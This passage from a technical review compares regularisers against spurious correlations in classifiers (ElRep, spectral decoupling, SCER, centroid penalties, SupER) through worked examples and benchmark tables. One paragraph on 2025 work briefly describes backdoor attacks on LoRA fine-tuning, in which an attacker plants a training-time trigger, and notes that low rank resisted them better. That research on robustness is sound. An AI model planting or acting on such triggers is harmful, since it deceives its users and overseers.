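| ColorMNIST, 95% correlation | 85.6% / 19.8% | 98.8% / 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% correlation | 52.0% / 0.1% | 71.4% / 51.4% |
| Waterbirds | 37.8% / 11.7% | 54.8% / 55.0% |

ERM has low recall because it memorises most of the minority training images and so gets them right. On Waterbirds, which has 240 minority images, the percentages correspond to 132 minority images among 241 flagged. Just Train Twice, which also uses a first network's mistakes, found 117 among 239. Park, Jung and colleagues don't report how much this 15-image advantage varies between runs. Kumar's blur test found more minority images (169), but it also flagged far more majority-group images.

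The method did help on a dataset that combined two collections of chest X-rays, where most images with pneumonia came from one collection and most without it came from the other. It reached 56.8% accuracy on minority images, compared with 41.7% for ERM.

The appendix also reports the only experiment that directly replaces the rank loss with a nuclear norm. The researchers first trained the networks without labels, then fitted a linear classifier. The table gives accuracy on minority images for two face-photo tasks.

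| Source of the images given extra weight | UTKFace (gender, with age as the cue) | CelebA (make-up, with gender as the cue) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of the ordinary network | 53.0% | 50.1% |
| Mistakes of a network with a nuclear-norm penalty | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| Mistakes of a network with the rank loss | 59.5% | 58.4% |

Park, Jung and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on test images, which inflates their results, and they call the nuclear-norm comparison preliminary. Still, the biased network trained with the nuclear norm was barely more useful than the ordinary one. The nuclear norm probably strengthened the bias much less than the rank loss did, so the harm in the other experiments is weak evidence against ElRep.

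### When a sparse penalty keeps the wrong feature

A penalty that does remove features can also go wrong. An example with two features shows this for the lasso, which matches the nuclear norm when features are uncorrelated. In the example, the label, the shape and the colour are each +1 or −1. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of examples, a correlation of 0.5, and the colour agrees in 80%, a correlation of 0.6. If their disagreements with the label are independent, the correlation between shape and colour is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

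Least squares without a penalty gives weights θ_s to shape and θ_c to colour that satisfy

$$\theta_s+0.3\,\theta_c=0.5,\qquad 0.3\,\theta_s+\theta_c=0.6$$

so θ_s ≈ 0.352 and θ_c ≈ 0.495. By the thresholds that Wen and colleagues derive, the lasso drops shape when its penalty reaches 1.3 × 0.352 ≈ 0.457, and drops colour at 0.495 + 0.3 × 0.352 = 0.6. Between these values it keeps colour alone.

If the colour agrees with the label in only 70% of examples, its correlation with the label is 0.4 and its correlation with the shape is 0.2. The same steps show that the lasso keeps only the shape for penalties between 0.375 and 0.5.

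| Colour agrees with the label in | Penalties that leave one feature | Feature that remains | Accuracy if colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.457 to 0.6 | Colour | 10% |
| 70% | 0.375 to 0.5 | Shape | 75% |

Changing the reliability of colour by ten points reverses the outcome. Adding the elastic net's squared penalty with λ₂ = 0.5 narrows the two ranges slightly, so they start at 0.475 and 0.385.

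The lasso does not change any predicted class in this example, because the feature it keeps already had the larger weight. Predictions change when many weak features together outweigh a few strong ones, as in Shi and colleagues' theorem. Removing the weaker feature also matters if someone later fits a new head, because the new head cannot use that feature.

### Label noise in ColorMNIST

The figure of 75% comes from the two-class version of ColorMNIST that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, then choose the colour to match the resulting label in 80% or 90% of training images. Because they choose the colour after flipping the labels, whether shape predicts the label correctly is independent of whether colour does, as the calculation assumes.

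The noise is there so that methods that simply keep the best predictor fail. Without it, shape would predict every label, and the most accurate classifier on the training set would ignore colour. The noise makes the premise of Shi and colleagues false by construction, so a low ElRep score on such data would not show that the penalty had malfunctioned.

Park, Jung and colleagues use a version of ColorMNIST with clean labels. The premise holds on only one of the two versions, so anyone comparing ColorMNIST results needs to know which one the researchers used.

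### Scale and the number of directions

Networks still use the spurious feature in Waterbirds and the clean version of ColorMNIST, even though the core feature is the better predictor in both, so something other than predictive strength must favour the spurious feature.

Scale is one such factor, because feature penalties act on the features rather than the scores. If the head gives colour twice the weight it gives shape, colour needs a feature only half as large to change the score by the same amount, and so incurs half the penalty. If we repeat the lasso calculation with colour right 70% of the time and half the penalty on colour, only colour remains when the penalty on shape is between 0.467 and 0.8. No penalty keeps only shape, even though shape is the better predictor.

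This is a problem for Wen and colleagues, who start from the finding that ERM's head overweights spurious features. With such a head, a penalty on features falls less heavily on the background than on the bird. The head can change during training, so the bird's disadvantage may not last, but the penalty does nothing to correct it.

The nuclear norm also charges more for a feature that occupies several directions. Suppose the network recognises colour with one feature that equals ±1 on all n images. It recognises shape with four detectors, each of which equals ±1 on a different quarter of the images and is zero elsewhere. The nuclear norms are

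$$\text{colour: }\sqrt{n}\qquad\qquad \text{shape: }4\sqrt{n/4}=2\sqrt{n}$$

The penalty for shape is twice as large, the same ratio as in the scale example. The squared Frobenius norm is n for both, so ElRep's second penalty doesn't push the model toward either one.

Limiting the rank tends to do more harm to features that occupy more directions, which explains much of the apparent conflict. In the theorem of Shi and colleagues, the spurious features occupy more than four times as many directions as the core features, so the limit hurts the spurious features more. In ColorMNIST, the uniform background colour needs only a few directions, while the ten handwritten shapes need many. To isolate this effect, Park, Jung and colleagues pasted random digits onto unrelated photographs and trained a network without labels, so that neither the digit nor the photograph could be the better predictor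 of a label. As they strengthened the rank loss, the features kept relatively more information about the simple digit than about the complex photograph.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* similarly separates the strength of the correlation from the simplicity of the spurious features, in a theory of linear regression. It measures strength by how much of one set of features the other set leaves unexplained, and simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of the spurious features' covariance matrix. A spurious feature with a large variance along one direction is simple in this sense, regardless of how reliable it is.

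### Related results from 2025 and 2026

In fine-tuning, low rank can remove a rare cue and still make a model less robust in other ways. LoRA adapts a large model by adding a low-rank change to its weights. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) varied this rank from 4 to 512. Lower-rank models were better at resisting backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger in some training examples so that the model responds to it later, but they suffered more when the attacker simply corrupted the training data. A planted trigger is a rare, artificial spurious feature. Low rank may filter out such rare features but keep common ones, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

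In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) strengthened the preference for simple functions in CLIP, a family of models trained on images and text. They measured simplicity by a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns relative to fine detail, not by rank. Models with a stronger preference were more accurate on new kinds of images but less resistant to attacks that alter an image slightly to cause an error. The best strength depended on the task, as one would expect if the simple features are sometimes core and sometimes spurious.

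MARLA, the method of Gourabathina and colleagues, avoids part of the problem. It gives extra weight to examples on which the network does badly, so it can select a direction that matters mainly for minority images. It considers ranks that cover 50% to 90% of the weighted variance. It also leaves the features unchanged, so a bad choice of directions loses no information.

### What can be checked without group labels

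| Condition | Low rank tends to help if | Low rank tends to strengthen the bias if |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive strength | Core features predict the training labels better | Spurious features predict them better |
| Scale | The head gives core features at least as much weight | The head gives spurious features more weight |
| Number of directions | Spurious features occupy many weak directions | Spurious features occupy a few strong ones |

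A team without group labels can partly check the first condition by having people relabel a random sample. If they agree with nearly all the original labels, some visible property determines the label, and few shortcuts will predict it as accurately. If they disagree with a quarter of the labels, as they would on the noisy ColorMNIST, a shortcut could easily predict the labels better than the visible property does.

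Scale and the number of directions are harder to check. Anyone can compute the singular values, the effective rank and the size of the head's weights, but these don't show which directions encode the bird. If the effective rank falls after adding a penalty, the network has lost directions, but those could include the ones that encode the bird.

The penalised network's mistakes are more useful. One can collect the training images that ERM classifies correctly but the penalised network gets wrong, and look for common features. If the penalty has strengthened a shortcut, many should contain a cue that usually goes with the other class. With the rank loss on ColorMNIST at a 95% correlation, nearly 99% of the mistakes were minority images, so the pattern would be obvious. On Waterbirds, 109 of the 241 mistakes came from majority groups, and someone who did not already suspect the backgrounds might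 miss the pattern.

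## Which other regularisers act on learned features?

A penalty on the size or rank of the features applies to the bird and the background alike. Other regularisers penalise the class scores, the correlations between features, or the differences between the groups' average features. Only the last of these needs group labels in training, but it can act on the background directly.

### Penalising the class scores

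*Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared class scores. With two classes and a margin m_i for each training example, the loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,m_i^2\Big]$$

The theory behind it gives each example a number α_i between 0 and 1, which at the end of training equals the example's weight in the gradient, 1/(1 + e^{m_i}). In a very wide network with ordinary weight decay, these numbers evolve as

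$$\dot\alpha=\eta\Big(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac1\lambda\,\alpha\,U S^2U^\top\Big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, S holds the strengths of the features, and U records how strongly each example contains each feature. The matrix US²Uᵀ couples the examples, so a strong feature that raises the margins of many images also changes what the network learns from the rest. With the penalty on the scores, S² is multiplied by its own inverse and the matrix disappears:

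$$\dot\alpha=\eta\Big(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Each α_i now evolves independently of the others.

The penalty might help for a simpler reason: it makes each example's loss lowest at a single margin m, where λm = 1/(1 + e^m). For λ = 0.01, that margin is about 3.4, and a larger margin increases the loss. Under ERM, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the network can always reduce it further on majority images by using the background. Shrinking the features and enlarging the head lowers ElRep's penalty but not this one, because the scores stay the same.

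Spectral decoupling does not remove the spurious feature. On the noisy two-class ColorMNIST, it reached 68.4% accuracy with the colours mostly reversed, compared with 23.7% for ERM and 67.1% for IRM, which needs separate environments. On coloured images with no digit, both ERM and spectral decoupling scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. However, the ERM network was almost completely certain of its predictions and the penalised network was not, so in the penalised network the shape of a digit could outweigh its colour. The researchers tuned every method on the test environment, so the results show what the penalty can do but do not estimate how well it would work in practice.

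On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, close to group DRO's 87.8%. The variant used there penalises the squared distance between the score and a target γ, with a separate λ and γ for each class. Separate targets can make a network predict "blond" more often, so some of the gain may come from correcting the label imbalance, as with balanced softmax, rather than from reducing gradient starvation.

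A later test showed the same dependence on class-specific settings. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) planted a cue in images of prostate tissue by cutting 16 small squares out of some of them. In training, 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones had the cut-outs. At test time, all the cancerous images had them and none of the benign ones did.

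| Training | Accuracy on cancerous images with cut-outs |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 52.3% |
| Spectral decoupling, separate settings for each class | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, cut-outs in every training image | 83.2% |

The plain penalty gave no improvement. The variant worked only after extensive tuning on the test images, and small changes to its settings made accuracy much worse. Pohjonen and colleagues found gains of up to 9.5 points on real images from outside sources, with a much simpler search. Their tests support using the method to improve generalisation, but they do not measure reliance on a known cue.

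### Keeping the margins equal

Puli and colleagues arrive at the same penalty by different reasoning. They point out that a key assumption of the theory of gradient starvation fails in their linear example, although spectral decoupling still works there. They argue instead that the penalty works by encouraging *uniform margins*, meaning the same margin on every example.

If the bird's shape determines the label, a classifier that uses only the bird can have the same margin b on every image. In the linear model, when there are more examples than inputs, a classifier with the same margin on every example also has to use only the core feature. Requiring a margin of b on n examples gives n linear equations for d weights. If n is greater than d, these equations almost always have only one solution, which puts a weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else. With more weights than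 examples, there are other solutions, including some that combine the background with memorised exceptions. The theorem therefore does not cover the large networks in the experiments.

Puli and colleagues test four *margin-control losses*, one of which is spectral decoupling. Another, called σ-stitch, follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u and then rises again as its mirror image:

$$\ell(m)=\log\Big(1+e^{-\min(m,\;2u-m)}\Big)$$

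With u = 2, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of 1. The σ-damp loss has a similar shape without the sharp corner, and marg-log adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the squared score.

The table gives worst-group accuracy over two random seeds. The first figure in each cell is for models chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The second is for models chosen by average accuracy with the classes weighted equally, which needs no group labels.

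| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

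All four losses beat ERM in every column. Their advantage over Just Train Twice is largest without group labels, where that method's score drops by more than 16 points on both CelebA and CivilComments. But Puli and colleagues also used separate settings for each class, so label balance may again explain part of the gain on CelebA. ERM's 72.8% on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

ERM's accuracy on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best ERM model came from epoch 13 of a run with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 on both majority and minority images. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings kept the margins small, much as their own loss functions do.

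Like weight decay and early stopping, a penalty on scores might improve the head without improving the features. Izmailov and colleagues left methods based on gradient starvation for future work. One could train new heads on balanced data, one over a network trained with spectral decoupling and one over an ERM network. Comparing the two would show whether the features differ.

### Penalising correlations between features

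Decorrelation penalties discourage features from varying together. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (2024) describes an early one called DeCov. For a batch of N images, let C_ij be the covariance of features i and j:

$$C_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_i^n-\mu_i)(h_j^n-\mu_j),\qquad \ell_{\text{DeCov}}=\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

Here h_i^n is feature i of image n, and μ_i is that feature's average over the batch. The penalty leaves out the diagonal entries, which are the features' variances. It applies to all pairs of features regardless of class, so it can be computed without labels. It is meant to discourage correlated features, which the rank loss of Park, Jung and colleagues rewards.

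Theory offers some support for decorrelation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that a linear regression learns no spurious correlation when the core and spurious features are uncorrelated in the data. But this result concerns the inputs, which a penalty on learned features leaves unchanged. A network can satisfy such a penalty while still mixing bird and background in its features.

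Suppose the bird b and the background a each equal +1 or −1 equally often, with a correlation of 0.9. A network with the two features b + a and b − a has a DeCov penalty of zero, because

$$\operatorname{Cov}(b+a,\;b-a)=\operatorname{Var}(b)-\operatorname{Var}(a)=0$$

The sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference a variance of 0.2. A head with weight decay would therefore rely mainly on the sum, which is zero for every minority image. The features are now uncorrelated, but they still don't separate the bird from the background. The network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features, since halving them divides the penalty by 16.

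Experiments on related penalties have shown little benefit. EnD pulls together the features of images with the same label and disentangles the features related to a bias. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) compares it with ordinary training on four versions of Waterbirds that differ in the strength of the bias. EnD changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.1 points. These are overall accuracies, so accuracy in one group could have changed by more.

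Deng and colleagues tested a narrower penalty on CelebA, the squared cosine of the angle between two directions. One direction runs between the average features of the two hair-colour classes, and the other between those of men and women. In one run per method, adding the penalty changed worst-group accuracy from 38.3% to 37.8% for ERM, from 75.7% to 76.9% for Just Train Twice, from 79.6% to 78.3% for DFR and from 66.5% to 66.1% for DebiAN. Only Learning from Failure gained much, rising from 50.9% to 62.8%. Deng and colleagues explain that making the two directions perpendicular leaves differences between men and women within each class, which a head can still use.

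### SCER and the differences between group means

With group labels, a penalty can target the background itself. Park and colleagues do this in SCER, short for Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization. Let μ_{y,a} be the average feature vector of images with bird y on background a. The *spurious direction* compares backgrounds for the same bird, and the *core direction* compares birds on the same background:

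$$\Delta_{\text{spur}}=\underset{y}{\text{avg}}\,\big(\mu_{y,\text{water}}-\mu_{y,\text{land}}\big),\qquad \Delta_{\text{core}}=\underset{a}{\text{avg}}\,\big(\mu_{\text{waterbird},a}-\mu_{\text{landbird},a}\big)$$

Let w_j be the head's weights for class j, m the number of classes and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. Park and colleagues define the spurious loss as an alignment multiplied by a magnitude, which simplifies to

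$$L_{\text{spur}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{w_j^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{w_j^\top\Sigma\,w_j}}$$

This measures how far a change of background moves the class scores, in standard deviations of those scores. The core loss has the same form with Δ_core. SCER adds both to the group DRO loss:

$$L_{\text{group DRO}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}L_{\text{spur}}-\lambda_{\text{core}}L_{\text{core}}$$

The minus sign lowers the loss when the head responds to the bird. Dividing by the standard deviation means that rescaling the features and the head has no effect. Replacing this scaling with ordinary Euclidean length lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 70.0% on ColorMNIST with a 95% correlation.

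#### The error formula

Park and colleagues justify the loss with a formula for a two-class head with one weight vector w. Write s and c for the distances that a change of background and a change of bird move its score, again in standard deviations. If the background pushes the score towards its usual label, the worst-group error is

$$E=\Phi\Big(\frac{s-c}{2}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

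The formula follows from the positions of the four groups. Suppose the training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Their average scores are s + c apart, and the threshold lies halfway between them, so waterbirds on water average (s + c)/2 above it. Waterbirds on land score s lower, so they average (c − s)/2 above it. With c = 3 and s = 1, the head misclassifies 2.3% of waterbirds on water and 15.9% of waterbirds on land. Removing the effect of the background would reduce the error on waterbirds on land to 6.7% if c stayed the same.

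This derivation makes strong assumptions:

- The features of each group follow a normal distribution, and all groups have the same covariance matrix.
- A change of background moves the average features equally for both birds, and a change of bird moves them equally on both backgrounds.
- The two classes are equally common, as are the two backgrounds, and minority groups are almost absent from training.

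LaBonte and colleagues found that minority features usually vary more than majority features of the same class, which conflicts with the assumption of equal covariance. Park and colleagues defend the assumption partly by citing neural collapse, but Hill and colleagues saw no collapse even after unusually long training. The formula is a reasonable motivation for SCER but a poor way to predict a real network's error.

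The loss as written also does not follow from the theorem. With two classes, only the difference between their weight vectors affects the prediction. If the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, their alignments cancel and both SCER losses are zero, however much the head uses the background. The paper's main text also takes the absolute value of each entry in the group differences, while the proof keeps the signs. If a change of background moves two features by (1, −1), the absolute difference is (1, 1), which has no alignment with a head whose weights are (1, −1), even though that head relies heavily on the background. The published code may handle signs differently.

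#### Results for SCER

The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs. Group DRO is the natural comparison because SCER includes its loss.

| Dataset | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 91.4 ± 0.1 |
| MetaShift | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 86.7 ± 0.8 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 ± 1.2 | 74.0 ± 1.0 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.5 |
| ColorMNIST, 80% correlation | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
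| ColorMNIST, 95% correlation | 70.7 ± 0.2 | 72.8 ± 0.3 |
| ColorMNIST, 99% correlation | 38.7 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 2.2 |
| ColorMNIST, one group missing | 44.1 ± 6.2 | 59.6 ± 1.0 |

The large gain on Waterbirds is misleading because Park and colleagues copied the 78.6% from an earlier benchmark, and group DRO with early stopping reaches 90.7%, half a point below SCER. Other methods also come close to SCER. DFR scores 91.0% on Waterbirds, and LISA, which trains on mixtures of images or texts from different groups, scores 73.7% on CivilComments. CPT, a 2024 method that uses group labels, beats SCER on the image benchmarks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists it at 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA.

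SCER's advantage is much clearer when a group is extremely rare or missing. In the last row of the table, the training set contained no images with one of the four combinations of label and colour, so Group DRO had no images from that group to upweight. SCER can still compare the two colours within the other class. If a change in colour moves both classes equally, as the theory assumes, the resulting direction also applies to the missing group. However, the colours in the validation data were balanced, so the missing group may still have influenced the choice of model.

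Both parts of the loss seem to contribute. On ColorMNIST with a 95% correlation, either part alone reached 71.6%, while the best combination reached 72.8%. SCER can also use groups inferred without human labels. Park and colleagues combined it with EIIL, which infers groups from a trained network's behaviour, and reached 72.6 ± 5.5% test accuracy on ColorMNIST, compared with 68.2 ± 7.0% for EIIL with group DRO. The difference is within the noise. EIIL's groups also matched the true ones more than 95% of the time, and such a close match is unlikely on harder data.

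### Pulling group averages together

The centroid penalty that Deng and colleagues tested on frozen backbones uses the same group averages in a simpler way. With C classes, d features and a spurious feature a that is 0 or 1, it is

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d}$$

Unlike SCER, this penalty does not depend on the head, so a network can lower it by shrinking its features and increasing the head's weights. The same is true of ElRep.

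Small groups also make the averages hard to compute. If a batch contains fewer than two images from a group, the program uses a stored average, which provides no gradient for that group. About 56% of random 128-image batches from Waterbirds would contain fewer than two images of waterbirds on land.

Even so, the penalty improved most methods. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 83.2% for ERM and from 88.8% to 89.9% for group DRO. Just Train Twice and DFR gained only 0.1 points each. ERM gained much more on UrbanCars, where its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 82.7%. The task in that dataset is to tell urban types of car from country types, and both the background and a nearby object are misleading.

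A probe could still recover gender in the frozen-backbone test because a feature can have the same average for men and women and still distinguish them. Suppose a feature equals 1 for every woman, 0 for 90% of men and 10 for the other 10%. Both averages are 1, so the penalty is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 separates 90% of the men from all the women.

One might respond by suppressing all variation along the direction that separates the two groups. Deng and colleagues tried this with

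$$L_{\text{spectral}}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(z\cdot w_{\text{spur}})}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{total}}(z)}$$

where z is an image's feature vector and w_spur is the direction from the average features of all women to those of all men. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA for one random seed.

| Method | No penalty | Variance penalty | Centroid penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.3% | 39.5% | 61.1% |
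| Learning from Failure | 50.9% | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.7% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| DFR | 79.6% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DebiAN | 66.5% | 46.7% | 77.2% |

The variance penalty lowered worst-group accuracy for every method except ERM. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information the network needs for the task. The direction is not class-specific, so it contains hair colour as well as gender.

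The group counts for Waterbirds show how strong this mixing can be. If bird type and background are each coded as +1 or −1, the average background differs by 2 between images with water and images with land, and the average bird type differs by 1.67, because most waterbirds are on water. A penalty on variance along this direction would suppress bird type almost as strongly as background. The centroid penalty avoids this by comparing groups within each class.

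The exact figures in this ablation are not very reliable. Learning from Failure scored 82.8% with the centroid penalty here but 61.7% over three runs in the main experiments. The scores also depend on the choice of checkpoint. When Deng and colleagues strengthened the centroid penalty for Just Train Twice, the checkpoint with the best average accuracy scored 0% on the worst group, while another from the same setting scored 73.9%. Still, DFR's 41-point drop with the variance penalty is unlikely to be just noise.

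### Superclasses instead of group labels

If the training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the labels alone cannot show whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, resolve this ambiguity with a *superclass*, a broader category that covers all the classes in the task. For Waterbirds, the superclass is "bird". Their method, SupER, works as follows:

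1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, produces features that vary as independently as possible. SupER divides these into a relevant part and an irrelevant part.
2. CLIP receives the name of the superclass and provides a map of the image regions that match it.
3. Two classifiers predict the label, one from each part. A penalty makes the relevant classifier's attention map resemble CLIP's map, and the other classifier's map resemble its inverse.
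4. A penalty on the relevant classifier's squared weights encourages it to use many features.
5. At test time, only the relevant classifier makes predictions.

The penalty on squared weights is based on a theorem about two features that are strongly correlated in training but uncorrelated at test time. If one of them is known to determine the label, a linear model should drop the other. If either could be the core feature, using both gives the smallest worst-case error once there is enough data. This supports the goal of Wen and colleagues to keep both the head and the wing of a bird, but CLIP's map provides a reason to drop the background, and ElRep has no equivalent. When both features are kept, the worst-case error is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation in training, so it is about five times as large at ρ = 0.9 as it would be without correlation.

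Liu and colleagues tested SupER on the usual Waterbirds dataset and on a version with no minority images in training.

| Worst-group accuracy | Usual Waterbirds | No minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 46.4 ± 6.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 5.5 |
| SupER | 84.4 ± 2.3 | 79.7 ± 1.7 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.4 |
| DFR | 89.7 ± 2.4 | 48.2 ± 0.4 |
| ERM on the bird alone | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 83.0 ± 0.5 |

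On the usual dataset, SupER does slightly worse than group DRO. Without minority images, it leads by a wide margin and comes within 3.3 points of a network trained and tested on birds with the backgrounds removed. Some methods beat that network on the usual dataset, which Liu and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting to the benchmark.

SupER needs no group labels in training, but it uses a lot of outside information from CLIP and from the person who names the superclass. On Spawrious, a set of dog images with misleading backgrounds, changing the superclass from "dog" to "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. An attention map works best when the core and spurious features occupy different parts of the image, so it would help little with ColorMNIST, where a digit's shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

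The table sets these methods beside ElRep. The labels column concerns training only, since several of the experiments used group labels to choose models.

| Method | Quantity penalised | Labels needed beyond the class | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElRep | Singular values of the features and their squares | None | Shrinking the features lowers the penalties without changing any prediction |
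| Spectral decoupling | Squared class scores | None | The spurious feature remains, and the plain form gave no gain on the planted cue in tissue images |
| Other margin-control losses | Large margins or scores | None | Memorised exceptions can also make the margins equal |
| DeCov | Covariance between different features | None | Uncorrelated features can each mix bird and background |
| SCER | The head's response to the background, less its response to the bird | Group labels or inferred groups | The alignments cancel if two classes have opposite weight vectors |
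| Centroid penalty | Distance between group averages within a class | Group labels | Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart |
| SupER | Mismatch with CLIP's attention map | Name of the superclass | A broader superclass lowers accuracy |

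## What does better worst-group accuracy cost in overall accuracy?

Methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy by a few points. For example, when Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads on balanced data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 18.0 points and training-weighted average accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Wen and colleagues present ElRep as an exception, with "minimum negative impacts on in-distribution predictions". Whether any method can avoid this loss depends on how well a network can predict the label from the core feature alone.

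### When the background carries extra information

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. If every bird is clearly visible and the training set is large, a network can learn to classify all 1,000 correctly by the bird alone. Ignoring the background then does not lower overall accuracy, because there are no mistakes that using it could correct.

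Now suppose reeds hide the bird in a fifth of the photographs in every group. For those photographs, a classifier can either predict from the background, which gives the correct label 95% of the time, or guess at random.

| Accuracy | Uses the background when the bird is hidden | Ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Majority groups | 100% | 90% |
| Minority groups | 80% | 90% |
| Average, same proportions as in training | 99% | 90% |

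Ignoring the background raises accuracy on the minority groups by ten points and lowers average accuracy by nine. No training method can avoid this loss, because the background is the only evidence about the hidden birds. If the bird is hidden in a share q of the images and the background matches the bird in a share α, accuracy rises by q/2 on the minority groups and falls by q(α − ½) on average. Average accuracy therefore falls by 2α − 1 points for each point the minority groups gain, or 0.9 points when α = 0.95.

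On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues lost only about 0.2 points of overall accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy they gained. This suggests that most of ERM's extra errors on minority images came from using the background even though the bird was visible. A better method can correct such errors with little loss of overall accuracy.

### When the core feature is hard to learn

Dropping a spurious feature can also be costly when the core features determine the label exactly but the training set is too small to show how. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, demonstrate this with linear regression. Suppose there are two core features, z₁ and z₂, and

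$$y=2z_1+2z_2,\qquad s=z_1+1.5\,z_2$$

The spurious feature s adds no information, since z₁ and z₂ determine it. The only training example has z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Without s, that solution predicts 2z₁, with a squared norm of 4. With s, it predicts z₁ + s, with a squared norm of 2. Since z₁ + s equals 2z₁ + 1.5z₂, the second prediction is much closer to the truth. For a new example with z = (1, 1), the correct answer is 4, and the solution predicts 2 without s and 3.5 with it. Using the spurious feature happens to approximate the effect of z₂, even though z₂ never varied in training.

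The guess can also be bad. Add a third core feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on z = (1, 0, 0), the model with s gives z₂ the correct weight of 2 but gives z₃ a weight of −2 instead of 2. The model without s gives both a weight of zero. Removing s therefore raises the error for a group that varies mainly in z₂ and lowers it for one that varies mainly in z₃. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated with mean zero, removing s raises the overall error when z₂ has more than three times the variance of z₃. Khani and Liang also prove that the relationship between s and the label is not enough to determine whether removing s will help, even if the two are independent in both training and test data.

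They then trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings, and they gave it to one network as an extra input. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
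| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by 25.8 points. In a similar test on toxic comments, removing identity terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. In a third test, on pairs of handwritten digits, the drop was 0.6 points. The gap between the two networks' accuracies in that test shrank as the training set grew, as one would expect if limited data caused the drop.

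The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second network on them without that input. The second network can learn the first one's useful predictions without needing the spurious feature. On CelebA, this recovered 0.7 of the percentage point lost in overall accuracy and kept nearly all of the worst group's gain. On the digits, it recovered the full 0.6 points, but accuracy on the minority pairs, which had risen from 53.4% to 64.1%, fell back to 56.7%.

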